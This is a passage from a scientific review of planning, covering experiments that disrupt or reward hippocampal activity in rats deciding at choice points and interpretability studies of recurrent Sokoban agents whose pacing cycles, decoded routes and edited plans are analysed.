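| Light-controlled silencing | Firing or signalling in neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein | Seconds to minutes, though some effects outlast the light |
| Closed-loop stimulation | Normal activity during one kind of event, each time the equipment detects it | A fraction of a second per event |

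A lesion affects more than the rat's choice, so a wrong turn could come from poor learning, memory or planning. Light and closed-loop stimulation can be timed to the moment of choice. But the same place cells help the rat track where it is, recall where it has been and look ahead, so timing alone does not isolate planning.

### Rats still pause after hippocampal damage

If VTE reflects a search carried out by the hippocampus, damage to the hippocampus should reduce it. Miles and colleagues cite an experiment by Hu and Amsel that found such a reduction in rats learning to tell visual cues apart. However, Hu and Amsel made their lesions with electric current, which may have damaged other brain areas too.

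Bett and colleagues used a toxin that kills neurons more selectively. They compared six lesioned rats with five that had sham surgery. The lesions destroyed an average of 82% of the cells in the dorsal (upper) hippocampus and 38% in the ventral (lower) part. The rats then ran a maze with two forks in a row and four goal boxes. Once a rat found the food, the experimenters left it in the same box for nine more trials before moving it. The rats had to jump a 14-centimetre gap to reach a box, so a wrong choice wasted more effort.

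The lesioned rats made more errors than the sham group, both before and after finding the food, but showed about as much VTE per trial. However, only the sham group reliably showed extra VTE before finding the food. In a separate task with black and white curtains, the lesions affected neither accuracy nor VTE.

A rat can therefore make these head movements with most of its dorsal hippocampus gone. The hippocampus may still contribute to the extra VTE that occurs when a rat doesn't know where the food is, but the evidence for this is weak. The drop in VTE after finding the food was statistically significant in the sham group and not in the lesioned group, which does not establish that the groups differed. With so few rats, the lesioned group could have had a smaller drop that the test missed.

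### Disrupting the hippocampus's partners

Other experiments target regions that work with the hippocampus. Schmidt and colleagues (2019) disrupted the medial prefrontal cortex in rats running Restaurant Row, the foraging task with separate zones for deciding and waiting. The rats showed less VTE and fewer theta sequences. Diehl and colleagues cite this kind of result as evidence that the dorsal part of this cortex interacts with the hippocampus during deliberation. The result also fits the idea that the prefrontal cortex helps start a search. But a rat that pauses less also moves differently, and movement affects theta sequences, so the change in behaviour could explain why there were fewer sequences.

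Kidder and colleagues (2021) used closed-loop disruption to narrow down when the medial prefrontal cortex matters. They concluded that it contributes to choice and deliberation, but not to remembering a location over a short delay.

The hippocampus also sends signals to the retrosplenial cortex, which helps relate a map of the surroundings to the animal's own viewpoint. Pinto-Correia, Caldeira-Bernardo and Remondes (2025), in *Optogenetic silencing of hippocampal inputs to the retrosplenial cortex*, silenced this connection in a T-shaped maze. A rat first ran down the only open arm, waited 15 seconds, and then had to choose the other arm. In sessions where light silenced the connection on some choice runs, rats chose correctly less often than control rats (73% versus 81%) and spent less time at the choice point. The experimenters interpreted the shorter time as hasty decision-making.

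The silencing was less precisely timed than the method is meant to allow. In those sessions, the rats did just as badly on trials without light as on trials with it, and the effect of one illuminated trial lasted for about three minutes. The light-sensitive protein may have changed the acidity inside the nerve endings, which can reduce signalling for minutes. The silencing could therefore have affected the rats' memory of the first run as well as the choice itself.

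### Silencing the hippocampus before the rat sets off

The most informative experiment limited the silencing to the time before a journey. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) used a square arena, 1.6 metres across, with six sand-filled wells and a start box on each side. One well contained food that a rat could dig up, and the food's location changed from day to day. The rats learned the day's location over six trials and had to find it again about 90 minutes later.

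Gobbo and colleagues trained rats to do this in two different ways:

- For map-based (allocentric) navigation, rats started from different boxes during the day, so they had to know where the well was in relation to the room.
- For body-centred (egocentric) navigation, rats started from the same box all day and could repeat the same movements, such as running forwards and to the right.

Several tests confirmed that the rats used these strategies. When curtains hid the landmarks, map-based rats performed at about chance, while body-centred rats did as well as before. Body-centred rats also coped when the experimenters rotated the start and the food to the opposite side of the arena. Map-based rats could find the well from a start box they had not used in that day's training.

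The score depended on how many wrong wells a rat dug in before it found the food:

performance = 1 − (wrong wells ÷ 5)

A rat that goes straight to the food scores 1, and a rat that tries one wrong well first scores 0.8. A rat that chose at random without repeating a well would try 2.5 wrong wells on average, for a score of 0.5. Trained rats averaged between 0.85 and 0.96 with either strategy.

In one set of rats, Gobbo and colleagues imaged the hippocampus during the ten seconds before each journey. Some of the active cells normally fire at wells in the arena, up to 1.5 metres away. In map-based rats, most of these cells represented a single well, while in body-centred rats they often represented two or more. Cells for the correct well were more active before correct choices than before errors. On the test trials, as the start approached, activity in map-based rats focused increasingly on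 the well they would visit first.

The cells represented the first well a rat would visit even before the first trial of the day, when the rat had no way to know where the food was. Their activity was therefore not just a memory of the food's location. But it could have reflected a choice the rat had already made, so the imaging could not show that the activity influenced the choice.

Gobbo and colleagues put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in the dorsal part of CA1, a subregion of the hippocampus, in a new set of rats. On two test days, red light silenced these neurons from the moment the rat received a pellet in the start box until it left the box. The door stayed shut for about 35 seconds of that time. On two later days, the light stayed on until the end of each trial. Days without light came in between.

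Silencing the neurons only in the start box made map-based rats choose significantly worse, but had no effect on body-centred rats. The light also had no effect on control rats that carried a harmless fluorescent protein. Keeping the light on throughout the trial seemed to lower map-based rats' scores slightly further, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The body-centred rats are a good control because they waited in the same boxes under the same light and also had to remember for 90 minutes which well had contained food. The silencing therefore did not simply distract the rats, reduce their appetite or erase everything they had learned that day.

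Silenced neurons briefly fire more than usual when the light goes off. In the start-box condition, this happened just as the rat entered the arena, so the burst could have disrupted navigation. The whole-trial condition helps to rule out this explanation, because the light stayed on throughout the trial, preventing a burst during the run, and the rats still chose badly.

It is less clear what the map-based rats lost. They may have been unable to look ahead to the well or to recall where it was on their map. They may also have been unsure which box they were in, because the experimenters disoriented them before each trial. Any of these problems could impair the choice, but only the first involves looking ahead. Map-based navigation is also arguably the harder task, so it may be more sensitive to any disturbance.

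These rats still chose better than chance. Gobbo and colleagues suggest that some hippocampal cells escaped the silencing, or that the rats worked out where they were after leaving the box. Body-centred navigation may rely more on the striatum, a region involved in habits. In an earlier experiment by Packard and McGaugh, rats that had come to rely on a habitual turn went back to choosing by place when a drug inactivated the striatum. An animal can therefore have both systems while only one guides its choice.

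Silencing also made map-based rats slower to leave after the door opened, particularly on days when the light stayed on throughout the trial. In Pinto-Correia and colleagues' experiment, rats made worse choices and spent *less* time at the choice point. Disrupting the hippocampus or its outputs can make a rat hesitate or rush, so the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much the rat is looking ahead.

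### Ripples as an alternative explanation

The light in Gobbo and colleagues' experiment affected more than theta sweeps. In five anaesthetised rats, it also reduced the sharp-wave ripples that accompany replay. Their imaging was too slow to show whether the cells active in the start box fired in sweeps, in replay or in no particular order.

Papale, Zielinski and colleagues (2016), in *Interplay between Hippocampal Sharp-Wave-Ripple Events and Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*, recorded hippocampal ripples in six rats on the adjustable-delay task. Ripples at the feeders were less frequent both before and after a lap with VTE. But VTE accounted for only about 0.01% of the variation in ripple rate, compared with about 20% for the number of sessions the rat had completed.

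At the choice point, theta was the dominant rhythm and ripples were absent, even during VTE. Most of the decoded activity represented the rat's actual location, and a small part represented the feeders. The feeder activity was split more evenly between the two sides on laps with VTE, while on other laps it favoured the side the rat was about to choose. This fits the idea that a rat showing VTE has not yet decided, although the differences were small.

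Papale and colleagues then reanalysed a 2012 experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, who had used closed-loop stimulation to break up ripples in rats learning to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped maze. Breaking up ripples caused more errors on outbound runs, but not on the simpler return runs to the centre. It also clearly increased VTE on the outbound runs, and the extra errors could not fully explain this increase.

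Rats therefore do not need normal ripples to show VTE. The most likely reason for the increase is that they learned the rule less well and so were less certain at the fork. Lost ripples could also explain what happened in the start box, even if sweeps played no part. Disrupting ripples led to worse choices and more hesitation, and silencing the hippocampus had the same two effects on map-based rats. However, Jadhav and colleagues disrupted ripples throughout learning, while Gobbo and colleagues silenced neurons only after the rats had learned the day's location, so the experiments are not equivalent.

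### Disrupting theta on the way to the fork

If a rat chooses by comparing sweeps down each arm, disrupting theta as it approaches the fork should impair its choice. Nakano and colleagues cite two experiments that interfered with the medial septum, which helps generate the theta rhythm, and did not find this. Quirk and colleagues found that rats chose worse when the disruption came as they returned from an arm, but not when it came as they ran up the central stem towards the fork. In the other experiment, stimulation while the rats were in the stem had no effect, but stimulation in the area where they waited between runs reduced both ripples and accuracy.

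These are the most direct results against the idea that rats choose by comparing sweeps at the fork. Nakano and colleagues take the results to suggest that theta helps store memories, while replay may help retrieve them. But the rats may already have chosen before they entered the stem. Tang and colleagues' results support this possibility, because the replay beforehand differed between correct and wrong choices but the sweeps did not. If so, disruption in the stem would come too late to affect the choice, and the result would not apply to a rat that stops at a fork because it is still undecided. Interfering with the septum may also have left enough of the sweeps intact for the rats to use in choosing.

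Researchers can also test whether sequences matter by disrupting the order in which place cells fire without silencing them. Gobbo and colleagues describe recent work in which this eliminated theta sequences and the ordered firing of replay. The disruption did not affect a simple task in which animals associated a setting with an outcome, but the animals did need ordered activity to navigate flexibly on a board with many food wells. This is better evidence that sequences are useful than silencing can provide, but it does not show whether the animals needed theta sequences, replay or both, because the manipulation disrupted both.

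### Rewarding rats for representing a distant place

An experimenter can also reward brain activity instead of removing it. Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, did this with six rats in a Y-shaped maze. At the start of each session, the rats explored both arms while a decoder learned which hippocampal activity went with which location. The rats then had to stay near a port in the central area, where they could not see the ends of the arms. When the decoder detected activity representing the far end of the target arm, a tone sounded and the rat could collect milk. The target arm switched every three days.

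All six rats earned the maximum of 75 rewards in at least some sessions. They represented the target about twice as often as they had in earlier sessions, when the experimenters rewarded them for turning their heads. They did not represent the nearer part of the same arm more often, so the training had not simply increased all representations of distant places.

About two-thirds to three-quarters of the rewarded representations included only the target or jumped straight to it. Only 1% to 4% moved along the arm in sequence. Most of the rewarded representations occurred while the rats were still, and only 6% to 11% coincided with ripples. A motionless rat can therefore represent a distant place without a ripple, so any look-ahead in Gobbo and colleagues' start box was not necessarily replay.

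Coulter and colleagues conclude that rats can deliberately produce these representations. The activity changed with the target, which is good evidence of control, but "deliberately" may go too far. Rewarding a pattern of activity with milk could make it more common, as it does with lever presses, without the rat intending to think of a place. A jump to one location is also not a plan, because it contains no sequence of actions. The rats did not choose between arms, so the experiment could not test whether the representations influence decisions. Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, used similar training to change how often replay occurs, rather than what it represents at a fork.

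### Changing what a sweep represents

None of these experiments changed the content of a sweep at a fork to see whether the rat's choice changed too. That would be the most direct test of whether rats use sweeps to choose. While a rat paused, the experimenter would add sweeps down the right arm, or replace leftward sweeps with rightward ones, and otherwise leave the hippocampus working normally.

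A change in the rat's choice would not by itself show planning, because a sweep might just draw the rat towards the place it represents. Outcome devaluation could distinguish planning from attraction. Suppose a rat learns to turn right for a food, the experimenter then makes that food unattractive, and the rat has not returned to the right arm since. Extra sweeps to the right should make the rat turn *left* more often if it uses sweeps to evaluate where each arm leads, but right more often if sweeps only attract it. No change would suggest that the rat does not use sweeps to choose.

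Parts of the technology for this already exist. Coulter and colleagues cite work in which artificially activating the representation of a distant place was enough to produce behaviour associated with that place. However, the animal may have responded as if it were already at that place, which would not require looking ahead. *RealtimeDecoder*, the software used in the neurofeedback work, can decode a rat's hippocampal activity and react within tens of milliseconds.

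That may still be too slow to change a sweep already in progress. The part of a theta cycle that represents places ahead lasts only about 60 milliseconds. The neurofeedback system averaged activity over 30 milliseconds and needed about 30 more to decode it, so a sweep would be nearly over by the time the system identified it. An experimenter could instead target the next cycle. If sweeps keep alternating between left and right while a rat pauses, the direction of one sweep would help predict the direction of the next.

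The experimenter would also need to activate the same place cells in a scrambled order. If that changed the rat's choices just as much, the rat would be responding to the places and not to a path between them.

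## Recurrent agents that pace before acting in Sokoban

Trained networks are much easier to experiment on than rats. Researchers can record every unit in a network, return it to the same position, and give it more time to compute without changing anything else. They have done all three with networks that play Sokoban, some of which walk in circles before they push a box.

### A game with lasting mistakes

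A Sokoban player pushes a box by walking into it, as long as the square beyond has no wall or other box. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there (*PACE*, 2026). If that corner isn't a target, the level is lost.

Other mistakes take longer to show. Suppose box A is close to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and box B has to go down the corridor to reach its own target. Pushing A onto its target first earns an immediate reward but blocks B's path. The player can avoid this by considering B's route before moving A. A learned rule such as "clear the corridor first" might also work, but the levels vary so much that the player would need many such rules.

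Walking is safer than pushing. A player that touches no box can always retrace its steps, so walking in a circle costs only time.

### The agent and how it learned

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in game model or search procedure. Their agent receives a picture of the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come. It learns by trial and error. When a game goes better than estimated, training makes the moves that led to that result more likely.

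The core of the network is a stack of convolutional recurrent layers. "Convolutional" means that each layer keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them all by the same rule, using the numbers for nearby squares. Because the layers are also recurrent, these numbers carry over from one round to the next. The best all-round version has three layers and runs the stack three times per move:

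new state = f(f(f(old state, board), board), board)

Each application of f is one pass through all three layers, and the network applies f three times before each move, which makes nine layers of computation. Because each layer works mainly with neighbouring squares, a long route across the board may take many passes to work out. The network can spread those passes over several moves because its state carries over from one move to the next.

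Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in component for simulating future moves. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues trained it on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one round per move, the gap was 33.5 points.

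Giving the network up to ten extra thinking steps at the start of each level, while the player stayed still, raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network whose state was not laid out like the board did not improve, so extra thinking steps do not help every recurrent network.

The first two tests are weak evidence of planning because a network with good learned rules could also generalise and learn quickly. The third is stronger evidence because a fixed mapping from board to move would gain nothing from seeing the same board again. The network must therefore be doing some useful computation during the delay, but it may not be comparing future courses of action.

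### What the extra time changes

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own version of the network for about two billion steps. With six thinking steps, it solved an extra 4.7% of medium levels, and the gain was slightly smaller with sixteen. They also trained a network with no recurrent state, which solved 97.9% of the standard test levels, compared with 99.3% for the recurrent one. The gap was larger on medium levels, where the non-recurrent network solved 59.4% and the recurrent one 76.6%. A network can therefore play most levels well without using time between moves, but the harder levels seem to favour a network that can use that time.

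Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, but the number of steps needed was at best weakly related to how many positions a standard search program had to examine. If the network searches, it probably does so differently from that program.

Extra time also made the network less greedy. In levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not without them, it placed its first box about four moves too early when it had no thinking steps. In one level, without thinking steps, it pushed box C first and then blocked box B's route while moving box A. With thinking steps, it pushed A first and left room for the others.

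Part of the benefit of thinking steps could come from preventing a disastrous opening move. Taufeeque and colleagues inferred that the extra time often led to a better solution, because even without thinking steps the network took more than six moves on average to place its first box. But a push in the first few moves can ruin a level without putting any box on a target, so that average doesn't rule out the first explanation.

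Extra thinking steps sometimes made the network's solution worse instead of better. In another level, they led the network to place box B first and then backtrack for the others, which took longer. The researchers also adapted the network to play on larger boards, where it solved one level only after 128 thinking steps but failed another when given 32 or more.

### Cycles that thinking steps can replace

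If the network benefits from extra time, training might teach it to take that time. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for cycles, in which the player returns to an earlier position without having touched a box. They found 13,702 separate cycles on the medium levels, most of which began within the first five moves. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports a median start at step 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority began much later.

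When the researchers gave the network six thinking steps at the start of each level, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. The small version of the network also paced, but thinking steps removed only about 60% of its early cycles. The researchers suggest that more of its cycles were accidental.

In a more precise test, the researchers inserted thinking steps just before a cycle, matching the number of steps to the cycle's length. If the network was about to walk a four-step circle, for example, it got four thinking steps instead. In 82.4% of cases, no cycle began within the same number of steps afterward, compared with 98.8% after real cycles. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed the same path as it had after the real cycle for at least 30 moves.

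This is good evidence that the walking itself usually doesn't matter. The player was not moving to get a better view, because the network receives the whole board from the start. In rats, it is much harder to rule out that the animal pauses to look around. But thinking steps were not a perfect substitute for walking, since the network began a new cycle soon afterwards in about one case in six.

The matching paths are weaker evidence that the network used the time to plan. If it had already chosen a route before the cycle began, it would follow that route whether it then circled, was given thinking steps, or had no delay.

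Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe on the network's internal state to predict which way each box would later move. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure that penalises both false predictions and missed ones. The score rose by 1.40 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.84 outside them, so the decoded plan changed more than 60% faster during cycles.

The comparison used moves from the same stage of other levels, so the faster change was not only because cycles occur early. But the levels with cycles may have been harder. If the agent's plans on those levels were less complete to begin with, they had more room to improve and might have improved just as fast without the cycles. In addition, the score measures how well the network's activity predicts the agent's later actions, so it would rise even if the network settled on a bad plan.

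### What a cycle costs

In Taufeeque and colleagues' version of Sokoban, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step. It earns 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. The agent therefore loses 0.4 points in a four-step cycle of pacing, which it would have to make up later for the pacing to be worthwhile.

It also delays every later reward. The training method discounts future rewards by 3% per step, so a reward on move k counts for:

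reward × 0.97^(k − 1)

In an invented example, the network can solve a level in 30 moves, the median solution length for the training levels. The four boxes reach their targets on moves 12, 18, 24 and 30. In a failed attempt, the first three boxes again reach their targets on moves 12, 18 and 24, but the fourth is stuck and the game runs to its 120-step limit.

| Outcome | Total points | Discounted points |
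|---|---|---|
| Solved without a cycle | 11.0 | 4.36 |
| Solved after a four-step cycle | 10.6 | 3.48 |
| Failed without a cycle | −9.0 | −1.44 |
| Failed after a four-step cycle | −9.0 | −1.65 |

The 20-point difference between success and failure is realistic. During training, the real network's success rate on medium levels rose from 47.9% to 76.6% and its average score rose from −0.98 to 4.52, which is about 19 points per extra level solved.

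The value of each strategy is:

chance of solving × points if solved + chance of failing × points if failed

If the network has a 50% chance of solving the level without pacing, the cycle has to raise that chance to only 51% to break even in total points. To break even in discounted points, which the network is trained to increase, the cycle has to raise it to about 61%. If the chance starts at 75%, the break-even chances are 76.5% and 89%. If it starts above about 85%, even a cycle that guaranteed success would reduce the expected discounted points.

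More than four-fifths of the loss in discounted return from pacing on a solved level is due to the delay to the rewards, and the rest is due to the step penalty. Guez and colleagues give the penalty as 0.01 points per step, a tenth of the figure in the later work, but even then pacing would reduce the return substantially.

These figures suggest that pacing on every level would be a bad strategy. Six thinking steps improved success on medium levels by only 4.7% on average, which is less than the improvement needed to justify the cycle in this example on most levels. Pacing could still be worthwhile if the network did it mainly on levels where the extra time helped a lot, or if it led to a shorter solution. A four-step cycle that saves five later moves can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make success more likely.

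The same reasoning may explain how the benefit of thinking steps changed during training. Most of the benefit appeared in the first 70 million training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to find good moves on those levels without thinking steps.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, give a more general account of this trade-off. They consider actions that bring no reward and change nothing except the agent's internal state. They prove that an optimal agent never takes such actions, because it could make the better choice immediately. An agent that is still learning may take one if:

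discount × value after the pause > value of acting now

The network should stop pacing once another pause would lose it more reward through delay than it would gain through a better choice. On this account, pacing is a sign that the network can't yet find the best move in the nine layers of computation it gets per move. The account assumes that no reward is negative, because an agent facing only penalties could learn to stall to put them off. Sokoban does have penalties, but the main one applies on every step, so the network can't avoid it by walking in circles.

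In Taufeeque and colleagues' game, the player has only four moves, one for each direction, and every step carries the same penalty. Researchers could also study pacing by adding a fifth move that leaves the player in place, with a smaller penalty than walking, and training the agent again. This test would be less informative than replacing the cycles, because training by reward favors an action with a smaller penalty whether or not the agent uses the time to compute. Standing still would be better evidence of planning if it occurred where the original agent paced and led to better solutions.

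### Could the pacing be something simpler?

The cycles could be aimless walking left over from exploration, because training slightly rewards the network for varying its choices so that it keeps trying new moves. But Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the non-recurrent network was trained the same way and almost never walked in cycles.

This is a weak control. A network with no memory responds the same way whenever it sees the same board, so one cycle could trap it for the rest of the level. Training therefore put much more pressure on that network to avoid cycles than on the recurrent one. The timing of the cycles is better evidence, because aimless walking should not be so concentrated at the start or disappear so readily when the network gets thinking steps.

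Late cycles may have a different cause. Once a level is unsolvable and no more boxes can reach a target, every move incurs the same penalty and none leads to a reward, so walking in circles is as good as any other path.

The network's state may simply need time to settle, and this explanation is harder to rule out. At the start of a level, the network has no earlier computation to build on, so its first few choices may be poor until its activity stabilises. This would explain why cycles occur early, why thinking steps replace them and why the decoded plan changes quickly during cycles.

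But settling and planning may be the same process here. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network extends possible box routes by a few squares in each round, while competing routes suppress one another until the strongest wins. A longer route therefore needs more rounds. If the network is settling on one of several possible routes, then settling is how it forms its plan, although the strongest route may not be the one with the best predicted outcome.

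*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that planning continues from move to move. It compared Sokoban networks with two and four layers, each run only once per move. The plan decoded from the two-layer network was less complete at first but caught up over the next few moves, and the two networks performed almost equally well. A network can therefore keep planning while the player walks. This suggests testing whether pacing is less common when the first box is far away, as it should be if the player can approach the box while the plan develops.

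An agent that has no need to pace can also take longer to act when a position is harder. Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, built a network that repeats its computation until its choice of move stops changing. The network used more repeats when more pushes remained, but only in games it went on to win.

Some cycles look more like indecision than planning. Taufeeque and colleagues made a simple level with one box next to a target and two equally good paths for the player. The player took three steps right, returned to the start and then went left, gaining nothing from the detour. This resembles the explanation that rats pause when their options have nearly equal values. The researchers don't report how many of the 13,702 cycles were of this kind.

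It is also unclear whether the network has an internal signal that it is pacing. A probe trained to detect whether the player was in a cycle had an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. A weak signal may exist, but the result gives little support to their description of the pacing as deliberate. Training could have favoured pacing without the network having a separate command to stop and compute.

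Pacing might be useful without involving look-ahead. In one of Hanna and Corrado's experiments, an agent in a small grid first learned to visit two corners, each associated with a letter. It then had to visit both in order, and learned to output each corner's letter before going there. The letters had no effect on the grid, but they activated routines the agent had already learned. A Sokoban network could likewise use a delay to switch from one learned policy to a better one without predicting the outcome of either.

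To test whether pacing improves play, researchers could stop the network just before a cycle, keep its internal state fixed and make it choose from the moves that do not begin the cycle, without giving it extra thinking steps. They would then compare its success with its success when it is allowed to pace, and when it gets as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. If blocking the cycles made no difference, they would be a harmless by-product. If blocking led to more failures and thinking steps prevented them, the extra time would explain the benefit, but researchers would have to examine the network's internal activity to tell whether it used that time to look ahead.

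## Reading and editing the plans of a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues trained a network with the same design as the one that paces, but for 250 million steps, an eighth as many as Taufeeque and colleagues used. They searched its internal activity for anything that could serve as a plan, tracked how that activity developed, and changed it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

### Two questions about every square

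Each layer of the network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. What can happen on a square depends mostly on its neighbours, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store a plan square by square. They asked two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the player next step onto it?
- In which direction will the player next push a box off it?

The answer to each question is up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the experimenters could fill them in only after the agent had finished the level.

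They then trained linear probes to predict these answers from the network's activity. A linear probe gives each possible answer a score:

score for answer k = w₁ × g₁ + w₂ × g₂ + … + w₃₂ × g₃₂

The g values are the 32 numbers one layer holds for the square, and the w values are the weights the probe has learned for answer k. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. With five answers, it has 5 × 32 = 160 weights. A larger version also uses the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. The experimenters trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games with new levels.

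The probes need to be small because a powerful one could compute a route itself, and the experimenters would then mistake that route for the network's plan. A probe that only adds up weighted numbers from one square can't compute a route across the board.

### How well the probes did

The player never returns to most squares, and boxes move across even fewer. A probe that always predicted "never" would be correct for roughly 80% of squares for the player and 90% for boxes. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five possible predictions and averaged them, so that each direction counted as much as "never". As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board, in which seven numbers represent each square. The table shows the averages.

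| Prediction | Squares the probe uses | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's next entry | 1 | 80% | 86% | 85% | 23% |
| Player's next entry | 9 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 46% |
| Next push of a box | 1 | 87% | 93% | 87% | 25% |
| Next push of a box | 9 | 94% | 95% | 94% | 52% |

Using nine squares instead of one doubled the scores from the raw board but added much less to the scores from the network. The network therefore seems to store most of what it computes about a square at that square.

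The baseline is easy to beat, though, because a linear probe given only one square of the raw board has no information about where the other boxes and targets are. An untrained network of the same design would be a stricter baseline, because its layers also pass information across the board. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test by training new probes on copies of the network saved every million steps. The scores rose mostly near the start of training, so the design alone does not explain them.

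The copies with higher probe scores tended to gain more from thinking steps. This is only weak evidence that the network used the decoded information to plan, because many abilities improve together early in training.

### Watching a plan form

When the experimenters drew the probe's outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes could change from one round of computation to the next, even while the player stood still.

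Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until they met, and several could grow in the same round. This resembles bidirectional search, which can be efficient because two short searches that meet in the middle often examine fewer positions than one long search. Sokoban suits this method well because the boxes and targets are both visible from the start.

The network also revised its routes. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor to a target. Pushing the box into the corridor would have cut the player off from another box, and within a few rounds the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target for the first three rounds. One of the boxes could not reach any other target, and the arrows for the other box then switched to a different target.

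Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play. When they blocked a planned route, the network found a new one in all five of their published examples, but when they removed a wall to open a better route, it switched to that route in only three of five. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them.

The network also produced routes on boards with no player, although it had never trained on such boards. This suggests that it uses a general procedure for connecting boxes to targets. But these are all selected examples on specially built levels, and they do not show how often the network revises a bad plan.

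A test with corridors of different lengths provides firmer evidence. One box sits beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end, so pushing the first box onto its target for an immediate reward blocks the corridor. The experimenters used 80 levels for each corridor length and counted how many thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half of them.

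| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

In the longest corridors, the decoded path for the player grew backwards from the far end. When the path reached the corridor's entrance, the plan changed from pushing the first box onto the target to pushing it out of the way.

The network needed more time when the consequence was further away, which links the benefit of extra time to look-ahead much more closely than an average improvement across levels does. However, any information takes longer to cross more squares in this network, so a simple signal that something remained to be done in the corridor would also have arrived later from further away. The decoded path makes this explanation less likely, but the experimenters had to change the path to find out whether the agent used it.

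### Writing a different plan

To edit the plan at a square, the experimenters added the probe's weights for the answer they wanted to the network's 32 numbers for that square:

new g = old g + w

The edit adds the probe's weights for a chosen answer to the network's activations at one square. This raises the probe's score for that answer by the sum of the squared weights, which is always positive, so it pushes the probe towards the new answer at that square whether or not the network uses the information. The useful evidence is whether the plan also changes at *other* squares and whether the agent follows it.

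Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which the player could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short option. They edited the agent's plan by marking the squares of the short route "never" and placing a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

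As a control, the researchers made the same edits with random weights of similar overall size. The table shows the average success rate over five sets of weights.

| Edited layer | Player's path, probe weights | Player's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
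| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the published examples, the network filled in the rest of the long route itself after the edit. This is good evidence that the decoded activity helps produce the agent's behaviour. Nobody has yet edited a rat's sweeps in this way.

The random edits worked surprisingly often in most conditions, and their success with the player's path varied widely between sets of weights. Perhaps any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The edits to the box's route in the third layer are the most convincing, because random edits almost never worked there.

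Without the "never" marks, the edits worked less often, especially for the player's path. Much of the effect on the player therefore came from closing the short path, which left the network to find the other one. Edits that were too weak or too strong also failed more often, probably because weak ones barely changed the plan and strong ones pushed the network's activity outside its normal range.

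Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the agent. They built 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking steps but usually solved with them. In one version, they wrote a single arrow at the mouth of the corridor, as if the network had already computed that the player would need to enter. With suitable settings, this let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The agent pushed the first box out of the way even though the arrow did not indicate where to push it.

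Of the editing results, this is the strongest evidence of planning. The experimenters supplied a conclusion that the network normally needs extra time to reach, and the agent acted on it. In another version, they directly wrote the direction in which to push the first box. That also worked in some layers, but it is less informative because it nearly tells the agent what to do next.

### Path channels and the rules that extend them

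The probes show what the network represents but not how it builds a route. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) studied the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all of them and found 20 that mark where a box will move in a particular direction, 10 that do the same for the player, and 29 that combine directions. They call these 59 the path channels.

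To test these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels carried over from one move to the next, while letting the channels recalculate from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The groups differed in size, so they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still reduced it by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends heavily on stored routes rather than just working out each move afresh.

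Some path channels mainly predict the next 10 moves, and others predict moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel, then copies it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

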